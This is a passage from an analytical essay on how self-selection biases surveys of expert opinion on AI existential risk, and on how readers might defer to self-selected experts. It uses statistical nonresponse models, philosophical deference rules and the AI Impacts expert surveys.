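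Miratrix and colleagues narrow the bounds by adding assumptions about the shape of the population's distribution. They used the university admission test scores of 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority to bound the average score if every Aymara student had taken the test. With a cap of 9, the range was 410 to 591, and assuming a symmetric distribution narrowed it to 426 to 578. Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for test scores but a bad one for estimates of existential risk, where the mean is often several times the median.

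#### Exponential tilting

The cap allows any pattern of selection up to a limit. Exponential tilting instead assumes a smooth pattern, in which the difference between respondents and nonrespondents grows steadily with the answer:

g(y) = f(y)·exp(γy) / [mean of exp(γy) among respondents]

Here f and g are again the distributions of answers among respondents and nonrespondents. They are identical if γ is zero, and nonrespondents are less worried than respondents if γ is negative. The formula is equivalent to assuming that each additional percentage point in a person's estimate multiplies their odds of responding by a constant factor. The replies contain no information about γ, so the analyst tries a range of values and reports how the result changes. *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) does this for a measure of blood sugar. The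 estimated average falls as the assumed tendency for healthier patients to be missing gets stronger.

If the response rate for the same ten answers is 15% and the odds of responding double with every 20 percentage points in the answer, the tilted nonrespondents average 6.8% and the population mean is 8.2%, about half the respondents' mean. This tilt implies response rates of 11% for people who would answer 0%, 33% for those who would answer 40% and 62% for those who would answer 75%. Such selection seems rather strong for a survey whose invitation described its topic only as progress in AI. If the odds double every 10 points, the population mean falls to 6.1%, but 95% of the people who would answer 75% would have to respond.

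Reversing the direction of selection has a much larger effect. If the odds of responding halve with every 20-point increase in the forecast, the population mean is 40.8%, because the one answer of 75% now represents nearly half of the nonrespondents. A mean can therefore be far more sensitive to missing pessimists than to missing doubters, although critics of these surveys usually have the doubters in mind.

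Some methods estimate the tilt instead of varying it. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (2025) estimates it for yes-or-no outcomes, but must assume a particular parametric form for the tilt because the distribution among nonrespondents is not identifiable in general. The more common approach is to vary the tilt and leave the analyst to judge which values are plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) emphasises that this analysis is only as useful as the researcher's understanding of the survey. It can show that a ratio of 1.37 would change the conclusion, but not whether the actual ratio was 1.1 or 3.

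### Selection models

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the strength of selection in 1979. In its simplest form, each person has some willingness to respond and replies if it exceeds a threshold. Willingness and the person's answer follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, then:

respondents' mean = population mean + ρ·σ·λ

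λ is the number of standard deviations by which the respondents' average willingness to respond exceeds the population's average. It depends only on the response rate, and is about 1.75 at a rate of 10%, 1.16 at 30% and 0 at 100%.

A survey with one response rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the population mean and ρσ. A second response rate from the same population gives a second equation. To get a second rate, the surveyor needs something that changes how many experts respond but not what they forecast, such as a payment offered to a random half of those invited.

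Suppose 10% of the unpaid group respond, with a mean forecast of 12%, and 30% of the paid group respond, with a mean forecast of 11%. The means differ by 1 point and the values of λ differ by 0.60, so ρσ is 1/0.60, or about 1.7 points. λ for the paid group is 1.16, so the population mean is 11 − 1.7 × 1.16, or about 9.1%.

That figure depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. The people who responded only because of the payment must have averaged 10.5%. If everyone who still didn't respond resembles them, the population mean is 10.7%. If the respondents' mean instead keeps falling linearly as the response rate rises, it reaches 7.5% at full response. All three assumptions fit the data from both groups exactly. Without any such assumption, the paid group's worst-case bounds on the population mean are 3.3% and 73.3%, and the unpaid group's bounds are too wide to narrow that range.

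The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 replies in each group and answers as spread out as in the 2023 survey, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 5 percentage points on either side of 9.1%, even if the model were exactly right. Extrapolating from 30% to 100% magnifies small errors in the two means.

Heckman's method fails if the variable used to predict participation also affects the estimate. Experience in safety research makes people more likely to respond to a survey on existential risk, but it is also related to their answers. Without a valid variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. A randomly assigned payment is a much better candidate, and Grace and colleagues tested one in a pilot. But a payment could still change the answers if it attracts people who click through carelessly, and it provides little information about people whom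 no realistic payment would persuade to respond.

The normal distribution is a particularly poor fit for estimates that cluster near zero. An analyst could instead apply the model to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone's estimate is at least 5%, or to log odds, after deciding how to handle answers of 0%.

### Extrapolating from early to late respondents

Many surveys don't randomly assign payments, but nearly all send reminders. If people who respond late are less willing to take part than people who respond immediately, the difference between their answers may indicate what people who never respond would say.

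*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2025) builds this idea into a Heckman-type model. Each reminder lowers the threshold for responding, and the change in answers from one wave to the next identifies the correlation. The paper applies the model to a survey of undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a response rate of 16%, close to that of the survey of AI authors. Among respondents, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to intend a career in entrepreneurship. The correction reduced this gap to 15 points. Men keen on entrepreneurship seemed to be overrepresented among respondents, and keen women underrepresented.

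Suppose 5% of the population respond to an invitation to a survey on existential risk, and their forecasts average 18%. Another 5% respond to the first reminder, and their forecasts average 14%. Under the normal model, the population mean is 4.6%, well below both observed averages. The model also implies that the forecasts of the next 5% to respond should average about 12.1%. If they average 15%, something is wrong with the model.

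Harris and colleagues use this kind of comparison as a test. They estimate the correlation from the first two requests and check whether it predicts the answers to later ones. Their data passed comfortably. But the test covers only people who eventually responded. The response rate was 16%, so the model still has to extrapolate to the other 84%.

The extrapolation fails if answers change while the survey is open. A frightening AI incident between the invitation and the last reminder could make late respondents more worried than early ones for reasons unrelated to their willingness to respond. This probably matters little for the 2023 survey, which was open to most people for only nine days. Reminders can also annoy people into answering carelessly.

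Researchers may also be reluctant to respond for different reasons. Someone who replies after the third reminder may simply have been travelling, while someone who never replies may think the whole subject is nonsense. The second isn't just a more extreme case of the first, so the trend among late respondents may provide no information about researchers who dismiss the subject. Harris and colleagues suggest that richer models could allow for two separate motives, such as intrinsic interest and social pressure, though these models require more data or further assumptions.

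### What an unselected comparison group would add

All these methods are substitutes for an unselected comparison group. The most direct way to get one would be to draw a random sample of the target population and pursue everyone in it, with large payments, phone calls and a very short questionnaire, until nearly all have answered. A surveyor who already has replies could save money by pursuing only a random sample of the nonrespondents. The question could also go on a form that everyone in the target population already has to complete, such as the registration form for a conference if the population is its attendees.

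The comparison group could be small. If 180 of 200 randomly chosen authors answered and averaged 8%, the worst-case bounds on the population mean would be 7.2% and 17.2%, plus about 3 points of sampling error on each side. That interval is far narrower than the 85-point interval from 2,778 volunteers. The population median would lie between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the 180 answers, before sampling error.

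A second volunteer survey, however large, would not provide an unselected comparison group. Neither would a random sample of the general public if the target population is AI researchers. People who answer after a reminder don't qualify either, since they also chose to respond. Müller and Bostrom's personal emails to nonrespondents were an improvement, but the few who answered were still self-selected.

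A surveyor with a good comparison group could measure the selection in the larger survey directly by comparing the two groups' answers. This would estimate what the population thinks, but most of that population has not studied the question. Even among respondents to the 2023 survey, only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A researcher who has never considered human extinction will probably still give a number if paid enough, but may make it up on the spot.

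A surveyor could pay the random sample to study existential risk for several weeks before answering. The answers would come closer to what informed but unselected people believe. But the choice of reading list could influence them, and participants who found the subject absurd might drop out first.

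## How to defer to experts who selected themselves

No random sample of researchers has studied existential risk, so a reader who wants to estimate its probability has to rely on people who chose the subject. Philosophers developed the best-known deference rules for cases like a weather forecaster or one's future self, where nobody drops out before giving a forecast. So applying these rules to a self-selected field takes some extra work.

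The simplest rule goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman, in 1988. A reader treats someone as an expert on a subject if, for every claim H about it and every probability x:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

A reader who defers to a weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance whenever the forecaster does. Elga (2006) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that this means deferring to both the forecaster's information and the forecaster's judgment. Whether a specialist in existential risk deserves such deference depends partly on how the reader came across them.

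### What one insider's agreement is worth

Suppose the evidence either favours a high risk of catastrophe or doesn't, and a reader who has no idea which gives each possibility a 50% probability. People who examine the case conclude "high risk" with probability 0.6 if the evidence favours it and 0.3 if it doesn't. Half of those who reach this conclusion stay in the field, compared with 5% of the rest. If 1,000 people examine the case, we should expect the following numbers.

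| | Evidence favours high risk | Evidence doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conclude "high risk" and stay | 300 | 150 |
| Conclude "high risk" and leave | 300 | 150 |
| Conclude otherwise and stay | 20 | 35 |
| Conclude otherwise and leave | 380 | 665 |
| Agreement inside the field | 94% | 81% |

The reader now meets a random insider, who says the risk is high. An insider has a 94% chance of saying this if the evidence favours high risk and an 81% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.81, or about 1.16, so the reader's probability that the evidence favours high risk rises only from 50% to 54%.

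If the reader's cousin had announced in advance that she would examine the case, her conclusion would count for much more than the insider's. The likelihood ratio for "high risk" would be 0.6/0.3 = 2, which raises the reader's probability of high risk to 67%. This would be true even if she were no cleverer than the insider, because the reader would have heard from her whatever she concluded, whereas most people who disagreed with the insider have left the field.

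The rest of the information is in how many people examined the case and left. Of the 1,000 who examined it, 320 stay in the field if the evidence favours high risk and 185 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.73, and 1.16 × 1.73 = 2. A reader who knew that 1,000 people had looked into the subject could learn a lot by counting the insiders. But hardly anyone records how many people read two books about existential risk and lost interest. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a field of 320 came from 1,000 examiners and evidence that favours high risk, or from 1,730 examiners and evidence that doesn't.

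To judge the evidence from a poll of the whole field, the reader would have to know the rates at which people stay in it. A few hundred answers are enough to tell 94% agreement from 81%, but if 1.4% of the doubters stay instead of 5%, agreement is 94% even when the evidence doesn't favour high risk.

An insider who disagrees with the field is far more informative than one who agrees. Doubters make up 6% of the field if the evidence favours high risk and 19% if it doesn't, so meeting one gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 against high risk and lowers the reader's probability of high risk from 50% to about 25%. The cousin's doubt would have given a ratio of only 1.75.

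If staying depends only on a person's conclusion, the correction is the same for every conclusion:

odds after hearing an insider = odds after hearing the cousin ÷ 1.73

Suppose examiners start from 50% and report the probability that their own examination justifies, which is 67% for those who conclude "high risk" and 36% for the others. Someone picked before examining the case is then an expert in Gaifman's sense, so the reader should adopt their number. For someone picked from the field, the reader should lower 67% to 54% and 36% to 25%.

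### Information and judgment

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes experts who deserve deference because they have more data from experts who are better at analysing data. A meteorologist with satellite images has data that the rest of us lack, while a good statistician may have only the data we have but analyse it better.

Most specialists in existential risk are closer to the statistician, because nearly all the evidence is public. (Employees of AI companies who have worked with unreleased models are a partial exception.) Self-selection is a bigger problem when readers defer to a specialist's judgment than when they defer to private information. If an anxious person joins the field and learns a new fact, the reader can ask for the fact and ignore the person's overall estimate. But a specialist whose supposed advantage is good judgment mostly has the estimate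 to offer, and that estimate also determined whether they stayed in the field.

Elga's rule for an advisor with good judgment but incomplete information is to treat them as a guru:

P(H | the guru's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

X is whatever the reader knows that the guru doesn't. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that someone has seeded the clouds. The person who seeded them should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding, rather than 5%.

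A reader can apply the guru rule to facts about selection. If the reader knows that only 185 of 1,000 examiners stayed and the insider doesn't, the right question is what the insider would think after learning this. In the example, an insider with good judgment would become nearly certain that the evidence doesn't favour high risk. But the reader's extra information is usually much vaguer. Many insiders also already know that their field is self-selected, as the organisers of the February 2026 survey did. When the reader knows nothing that the insider doesn't, the guru rule reduces to Gaifman's.

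The guru rule also assumes that selection hasn't affected judgment. If the field mainly attracts people who overestimate every danger, an insider's estimate conditional on X will also be too high. Elga compares such an insider to a forecaster who has plenty of data but is drunk.

Elga proposes a more flexible rule for advisors whose judgment is imperfect. Someone who finds that an advisor disagrees should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking through the issue, given what they have since learned about the circumstances. If a friend can't think straight in the heat, and someone would have expected the friend to be at fault in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, that person should be 80% confident of being right when one occurs.

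Self-selection can count as a circumstance in this sense. Before looking at any arguments about existential risk, a reader can ask how often people who join a field because they already accept its main claim turn out to be right about it. Unlike the expert and guru rules, this rule can account for any kind of selection, including a field's tendency to attract anxious people. But the reader has to estimate that frequency. Elga offers no general way to decide how much deference a given advisor deserves, because he considers the question huge and dependent on the subject.

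### Letting an insider decide

Many insiders aren't sure that their own opinions are the ones to follow. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest and show that modesty makes the general form of Gaifman's rule inconsistent. A reader who learns exactly what a modest expert's opinions are is certain that these are the expert's opinions, but the expert is not, so the reader can't copy all of the expert's probabilities.

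The usual repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. If the expert learned that they were the expert, they could infer which possibility is true and would become certain of it. A person who starts at 50% can therefore satisfy the rule while knowing that every bet on the possibility the expert favours will lose.

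Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision for you. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, for every quantity and every threshold t, your estimate be at least t once you learn that the expert's is at least t. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

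The random insider in the worked example fails this test, since a reader who hears "at least 67%" should raise their estimate only to 54%. The reader can therefore lose money by letting this insider decide whether to buy them a ticket that pays $1 if the evidence favours high risk. At 60 cents, an insider at 67% will buy the ticket, and the reader should expect to lose about 6 cents on every purchase. At 40 cents, an insider at 67% will buy and one at 36% will not, so the reader should expect to gain about 12 cents by letting the insider choose, compared with 10 cents from always buying.

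Self-selection has made the insider's estimates too high for some decisions, but the insider is still useful and not someone to bet against. If the reader first divides the insider's odds by 1.73, delegating to the insider does no harm at either price.

Dorst and colleagues add that when people defer to others, they mostly do so on some questions and not others. People trust their political opponents about what a news channel reported, for example, but not about whether the report was correct. A reader could trust safety researchers about how a particular training method fails while doubting their overall probability of catastrophe. This makes sense if people joined or left the field because of that overall probability, though their opinions on narrower questions will often be correlated with it.

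### Who hears all the arguments

People who doubt a surprising claim sometimes hear that they haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have accept the claim. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length from an essay by the economist Philip Trammell that explains how this can be true and still be poor evidence for the claim.

In Trammell's account, people hear a first round of arguments and stop if they aren't convinced. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and again either stop or continue. Each person judges an argument's strength with some random error, so some people get through each round by luck. After a few rounds, most of those still listening may believe the claim, even if most people would reject it if they heard all the arguments.

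A long chain of plausible steps makes this worse. If a case has five steps, and 80% of people accept each one regardless of what they think of the others, only 33% would accept all five. The other two-thirds are doubters, but they disagree about where the case goes wrong. Because people stop at the first step they reject, only 41% reach the fifth, and 80% of those accept it. Believers can truthfully say that four-fifths of the people who heard the whole case agree with them, and that four-fifths of those who considered any particular doubter's objection rejected it.

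The filter is stronger if some people are easier to persuade in general. If half the population accepts each step with probability 95% and the other half with probability 65%, the average is still 80%. But the easily persuaded half makes up 82% of the people who reach the fifth step, and 90% of all the people who reach that step accept it.

Trammell's argument shows that agreement among the people who heard the whole case is weak evidence for the claim, much like the insider's agreement, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.16. The claim could still be true. If all five steps are sound, the people who dropped out were wrong, and the numbers are exactly the same.

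In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner questioned whether people hear arguments one at a time and stop at the first bad one. They may instead sample many arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the subject. Steiner doubted that this makes much difference, and I agree, because doubters would still hear less of the case than believers.

Another commenter, Raemon, made the more serious objection that a reader can look at what critics say instead of counting them. Raemon read replies to the case for AI risk over about four years and became more worried, because the critics seemed to misunderstand its main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence for the case, but thought selection effects were so strong that arguments could only ever provide limited evidence.

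Selection also affects the published replies. Someone who gives up on the argument at its first step has little reason to spend a month carefully rebutting the fifth, so these replies may be much worse than the best objections that the people who left could have made. Raemon has since found critics who engage with most of the real points, but none whose counterarguments make the danger seem small.

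Judging critics by their replies can also be circular. Elga imagines two friends who consider each other equally good at judging horse races and who disagree about many of them. If one friend were 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, that friend would end up almost certain of being the better judge, without learning who won any of the races. An insider who thinks critics incompetent because they keep reaching the wrong conclusion makes the same mistake. Raemon's reason is better, because misunderstanding an argument is different from rejecting it, and a reader can check for misunderstanding by seeing whether the critic restates the argument correctly.

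If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, Elga thinks the first may reasonably favour their own answer because the other looks absurd. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of such disputes before, neither should favour their own. In disputes about existential risk, each side often seems to find the other's answer absurd, but nobody has a record of how earlier disputes came out.

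Weak arguments at the start can protect the later ones from criticism. 1a3orn makes this point in an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, and compares it to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives away everyone who would have seen through the scheme later. If 80% of 1,000 people accept the first step, 800 are left to look for mistakes in the second, compared with 200 if only 20% accept it. 1a3orn thinks belief systems can develop this structure even if everyone involved is sincere. But true and surprising claims also drive people away at the start, so a reader can't tell from the strangeness of a first step whether it is a weak argument or a surprising truth.

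Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are far more capable than everyone else, so a small group whose reasoning outsiders can't follow may be right. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a group from one that is wrong because of how its members selected themselves.

Trammell's argument matters less in fields where others can check the experts' conclusions. People who find number theory pointless also leave it early, but nobody distrusts number theorists for that reason, because anyone with the training can check a proof, no matter who stayed in the field. Specialists in existential risk have no comparable check on their overall probabilities, and accuracy on other forecasts is only a partial substitute.

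### Which arguments get found

A reader who ignores people's opinions and looks only at arguments still depends on who chose to look for arguments. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that arguments about AI risk are a selected sample, because capable people had spent years developing the case for the danger and nobody had put similar effort into the case against. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that we should expect the same pattern if the danger is real, because people would notice it, work on it and end up with a lot of good arguments.

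Both points hold in a simple model. Suppose people have spent 90 person-years looking for arguments that the risk is high and 10 looking for arguments that it is low. Each year of searching yields an average of 0.3 persuasive arguments for the correct side or 0.1 for the wrong one. If the risk is high, they should find 27 arguments for high risk and 1 for low risk. If the risk is low, they should find 9 for high risk and 3 for low risk. High risk has more arguments in both cases, as Sempere feared. But a lopsided count isn't evidence against the danger, and a reader who knew how much effort had gone into each side could easily tell from the counts which case was true.

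In practice nobody knows these totals, partly because people seldom write up a year in which they looked for an argument and found none. The yield may also change over time, since the best arguments are often the easiest to find. Counting arguments is also crude, because a single decisive one can outweigh 27 suggestive ones.

A funder could help by paying capable people to look for arguments on the neglected side. If 20 more person-years produced two new arguments that the risk is low, that would match the yield we expect if that side is wrong, while six would match the yield we expect if it is right. The researchers would have to believe that they would be paid the same if they reported finding nothing.

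### Selection among the sceptics

In online arguments about why safety researchers give higher estimates than general forecasters, someone usually says that selection affects both groups, since forecasters who came to think the risk was high may have left for safety research.

In the worked example, selection weakens both outsiders' doubt and insiders' agreement as evidence, but it weakens insiders' agreement more. Among the examiners who left the field, 56% are doubters if the evidence favours high risk and 82% if it doesn't, so one such person's doubt has a likelihood ratio of 1.46 against high risk, compared with 1.75 for the cousin's doubt. The ratio for an insider's agreement fell further, from 2 to 1.16, because the field lost 95% of the doubters, while the group outside is missing only half of the worried. If doubters had been as likely to stay as the worried were to leave, the two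 effects would have been much closer in size.

People who examined the case for high risk, found it convincing and left the field anyway are unusually informative. They make up 44% of leavers if the evidence favours high risk and 18% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. In a few conversations, a reader will learn most from worried people outside the field and doubters inside it.

Many general forecasters, though, had probably never studied existential risk before someone asked them to forecast it, so the field can't have drawn very many worried people from their ranks. Suppose 30 of 1,000 potential panellists put the risk at 20% and went into safety research instead. If the remaining 970 average 1%, the full group would have averaged 1.6%. Departures like these would have lowered the average from 5% to 1% only if 21% of the group had left. So selection does affect both groups, but it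 probably explains little of the general forecasters' scepticism. Their lack of familiarity with the subject could matter more.

People who make these arguments often cite motives as well. Safety researchers' jobs may depend on the risk being high, and AI developers' profits may depend on its seeming low. Motives like these surely affect some people, but they are so easy to find on either side that a reader can't use them to decide which way to correct a forecast.

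### Four practical rules

Suppose insiders put the risk at 20% and outsiders at 2%. A reader could ignore the insiders, discount their estimate by a fixed factor, average the two estimates, or judge the arguments directly.

**Ignoring the insiders** leaves the reader at 2%, or at whatever they believed before. The case for this is that an insider's agreement carries too little information to matter, and that the rule protects the reader from fields like astrology, whose practitioners nearly all believe in it. The case against is that the rule also discards the insiders' facts and arguments, and the opinions of insiders who disagree with their field. It would also make most dangers impossible to warn people about, because people who study a danger closely usually take it seriously. And the outsiders' 2% may just be a first impression rather than a neutral starting point.

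**A fixed discount** keeps some of the insiders' information, and in the worked example it is exactly right for a single insider. Dividing the odds of a 20% estimate by 1.73 gives 12.6%. But nobody has measured the factor, which depends on how much more likely examiners are to stay if the evidence favours high risk, and therefore on the people who left.

The model limits how large the discount can be. If no doubters stayed, the factor would be 2, and an insider's 20% would become 11%, which is what the insider believed before examining the case. Selection on conclusions can make agreement worthless as evidence, but it can't turn it into evidence against high risk, as long as doubters are no more likely to stay than the worried. A reader who divides every insider's estimate by ten must therefore think something else is wrong, such as that insiders started with inflated probabilities.

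The discount also has to apply to each insider separately. If ten independent insiders all say "high risk", their combined likelihood ratio is about 4. Treating them as ten cousins and discounting the result once would give about 590. Real insiders share friends and reading lists, so even 4 may be too high.

**Averaging** the two groups' probabilities with equal weights gives 11%. Dorst and colleagues' results provide some support for averaging. If a reader would defer to whichever group is the real expert but doesn't know which one that is, the reader's probability should be some average of the two groups'. In the simplest case, each group's weight is the reader's probability that it is the expert, so a reader who gives the insiders a 30% chance should say 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

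Averaging is easy and avoids extreme errors, but the result depends heavily on the weights, which depend on what the reader thinks of the selection process. Equal weights can also mislead when each side has separate evidence. If the reader in the worked example hears 67% from a random insider and 36% from a random doubter who left, the average is 52%, but the correct answer is 44%, because the insider was very likely to say "high risk" anyway. Elga thinks that people should give the opinions of their equals the same weight as their own, but explicitly denies that this generally means averaging probabilities.

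**Judging the arguments directly** makes the reader one more examiner. In the worked example, the reader's own conclusion of "high risk" would have a likelihood ratio of 2, as much as the agreement of nearly five independent insiders. This holds even if the reader is no better a judge than the insiders. Elga's horse-race argument is against giving one's own opinion extra weight just because it is one's own, but here the extra weight comes from the lack of selection, since the reader will know their own conclusion whichever way it goes.

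The main problem with readers judging the arguments themselves is that few can do it as well as people who have worked on them for years. If a reader would be almost as likely to reach a conclusion when it is false as when it is true, the fact that they reached it is very weak evidence. Readers who rely on the insiders' best-known book will also tend to make the insiders' mistakes, in which case their conclusion isn't independent evidence. Elga discusses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's view that a person who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion when equally capable people disagree. That view doesn't help a reader find out which side is right about existential risk.

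For most readers, a mixture seems better than any of the four rules alone. They can take facts and arguments from insiders, give little weight to agreement among insiders, and pay particular attention to people whose conclusions would usually have led them to work elsewhere. How much readers should trust their own assessment of the arguments depends on how well they understand the subject and whether they would have kept reading if the first few arguments had seemed weak.

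## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known attempt to learn how AI researchers in general estimate existential risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is a good test of how much can be done about self-selection, because the organisers tried hard to prevent it and to measure whatever remained.

### Who got the survey and who answered

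Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They wrote to every address, so interest in existential risk did not affect who was invited. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they offered nearly everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

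About 18,500 of the addresses worked. Roughly 15,200 recipients never opened the survey, 492 opened it without answering anything, and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

Most of the researchers who didn't take part therefore never saw any of the questions and could react only to the invitation. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so people who knew AI Impacts could guess that the survey would ask about risk.

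For the survey's long-run question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent was also given one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

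| Version of the extinction question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version of the question should get lower answers than the first. Its mean answer is instead 3 points higher. A computer assigned the versions at random, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Changing the wording can therefore shift the mean as much as moderate self-selection can, and reweighting the respondents won't correct for the effect of wording.

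These opinions date from October 2023. The results of the next round, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first version of the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

Opinion changed less than the change in the median suggests. With the three versions of the question combined, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Many people answer with round numbers, so this shift of a few points moved the median from one popular answer to the next. The mean for the first version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

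Selection alone could have produced the whole shift. The share of respondents who say "at least 10%" would have risen by this much, without anyone changing their mind, if their response rate relative to everyone else's had been about 1.2 times what it was in 2023. A change of that size is possible, since the overall response rate fell from 15% to 10%. But a year of rapid AI progress could easily have made researchers more worried, and the published totals fit either explanation.

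The organisers also think the 2024 survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Payments and reminders can't fix this, since a researcher who publishes nothing never gets an invitation.

### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They used public information to work out each person's gender, region, citation count, type of employer and the year they began their PhD.

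People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited authors were also less likely to respond, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

If 30% of the nonrespondents worked in industry, about 10% of industry researchers replied, compared with 17% of everyone else. If more worried researchers were that much likelier to reply than less worried ones, the gap would exceed the tipping ratio of 1.37, and the true median on the long-run question would be below 5%. The gap between industry and academia hardly matters, because both groups had a median of 5% on the extinction question, and reweighting two groups with the same median doesn't change the combined median.

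Correcting for the other traits wouldn't change much either. Women made up about a tenth of the samples, so even if their average estimate were 10 points below men's, weighting them to their true share would lower the overall mean by only about 0.3 points. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so giving the Asia-educated group more weight would, if anything, raise the aggregate.

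Seniority could bias the sample, since senior researchers get more email and ignore more of it. But 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, close to the 57.8% of all respondents who did. The biggest gap was for respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% of whom did so. If this group made up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, correcting for the difference would lower the overall share from 57.8% to 56.7%.

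The comparison is good evidence that these five traits didn't distort the results much, but weak evidence about selection on opinion. The traits barely predict opinion, so a survey could match the population on all five and still miss half of the doubters.

A more informative trait would be whether someone had signed one of the public letters about AI risk that circulated in 2023. The signatures are public and AI Impacts has the full list of people it invited, so it could match the names and compare response rates for signers and everyone else. If signers were three times as likely to respond, that would be direct evidence that concern about AI risk affected who responded. If they were equally likely, we could be more confident in the survey's medians, although most people who worry about AI probably never sign a public letter.

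### People who saw the questions and left

Some critics suspect that people who doubt the risk opened the survey, disliked the questions and gave up. Grace replied to this and other objections in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, with a worst-case calculation. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

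This calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. AI Impacts notes that they could see at most three pages of questions, and that only the third mentioned extinction. In the worst case, all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. If half of them would have answered below 5% and the other half resembled the respondents, the share would be about 53%. The second assumption seems much closer to the truth, since people also close surveys because they are busy.

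Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives a rough check on the effect of dropping out, because 73% of respondents finished the first and 95% finished the second. If the people who dropped out in 2022 had mostly been skeptical of the risk, estimates should have fallen in 2023. The mean answer to the first version of the extinction question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and any rise in concern that followed could have offset a fall.

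### Interest in the subject

Another worry is that people who already cared about existential risk made up a large share of respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and that the subject was a particular interest. Nearly all AI safety researchers would presumably say the same, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample.

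A group that size can't account for the median. Even if all of these people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and an analyst removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would still give at least 5%. Removing them all overcorrects, because any fair sample of AI researchers would include some people with a strong interest in the subject.

Two tables in Grace and colleagues contradict each other, so it is harder to tell how closely interest and concern are related among the respondents. The first table gives, for each extreme outcome of the long-run question, the share of people who thought it more than 10% likely.

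| | Had thought little or very little (621 people) | Had thought a lot or a great deal (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

On these figures, people who have thought more about the subject are far more pessimistic. The other table puts the median for extremely good outcomes at 15% among people who have thought more and 10% among those who have thought less, which is the opposite order. It also gives both groups a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

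The overall results suggest that the first table is wrong. Of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question, 38%, or about 1,020, put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. The two groups in the first table would already account for about 1,000 of them. That would leave only about 20 among the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 2%, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

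Swapping the two numbers in the right-hand column solves the problem. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance is then 34% among people who had thought little, about 37% among those who had thought a moderate amount, and 41% among those who had thought a lot. The medians also fit if "more than 10%" in the first table means "at least 10%". So someone probably transposed the two figures, and the relationship between interest and concern is much weaker than the table implies.

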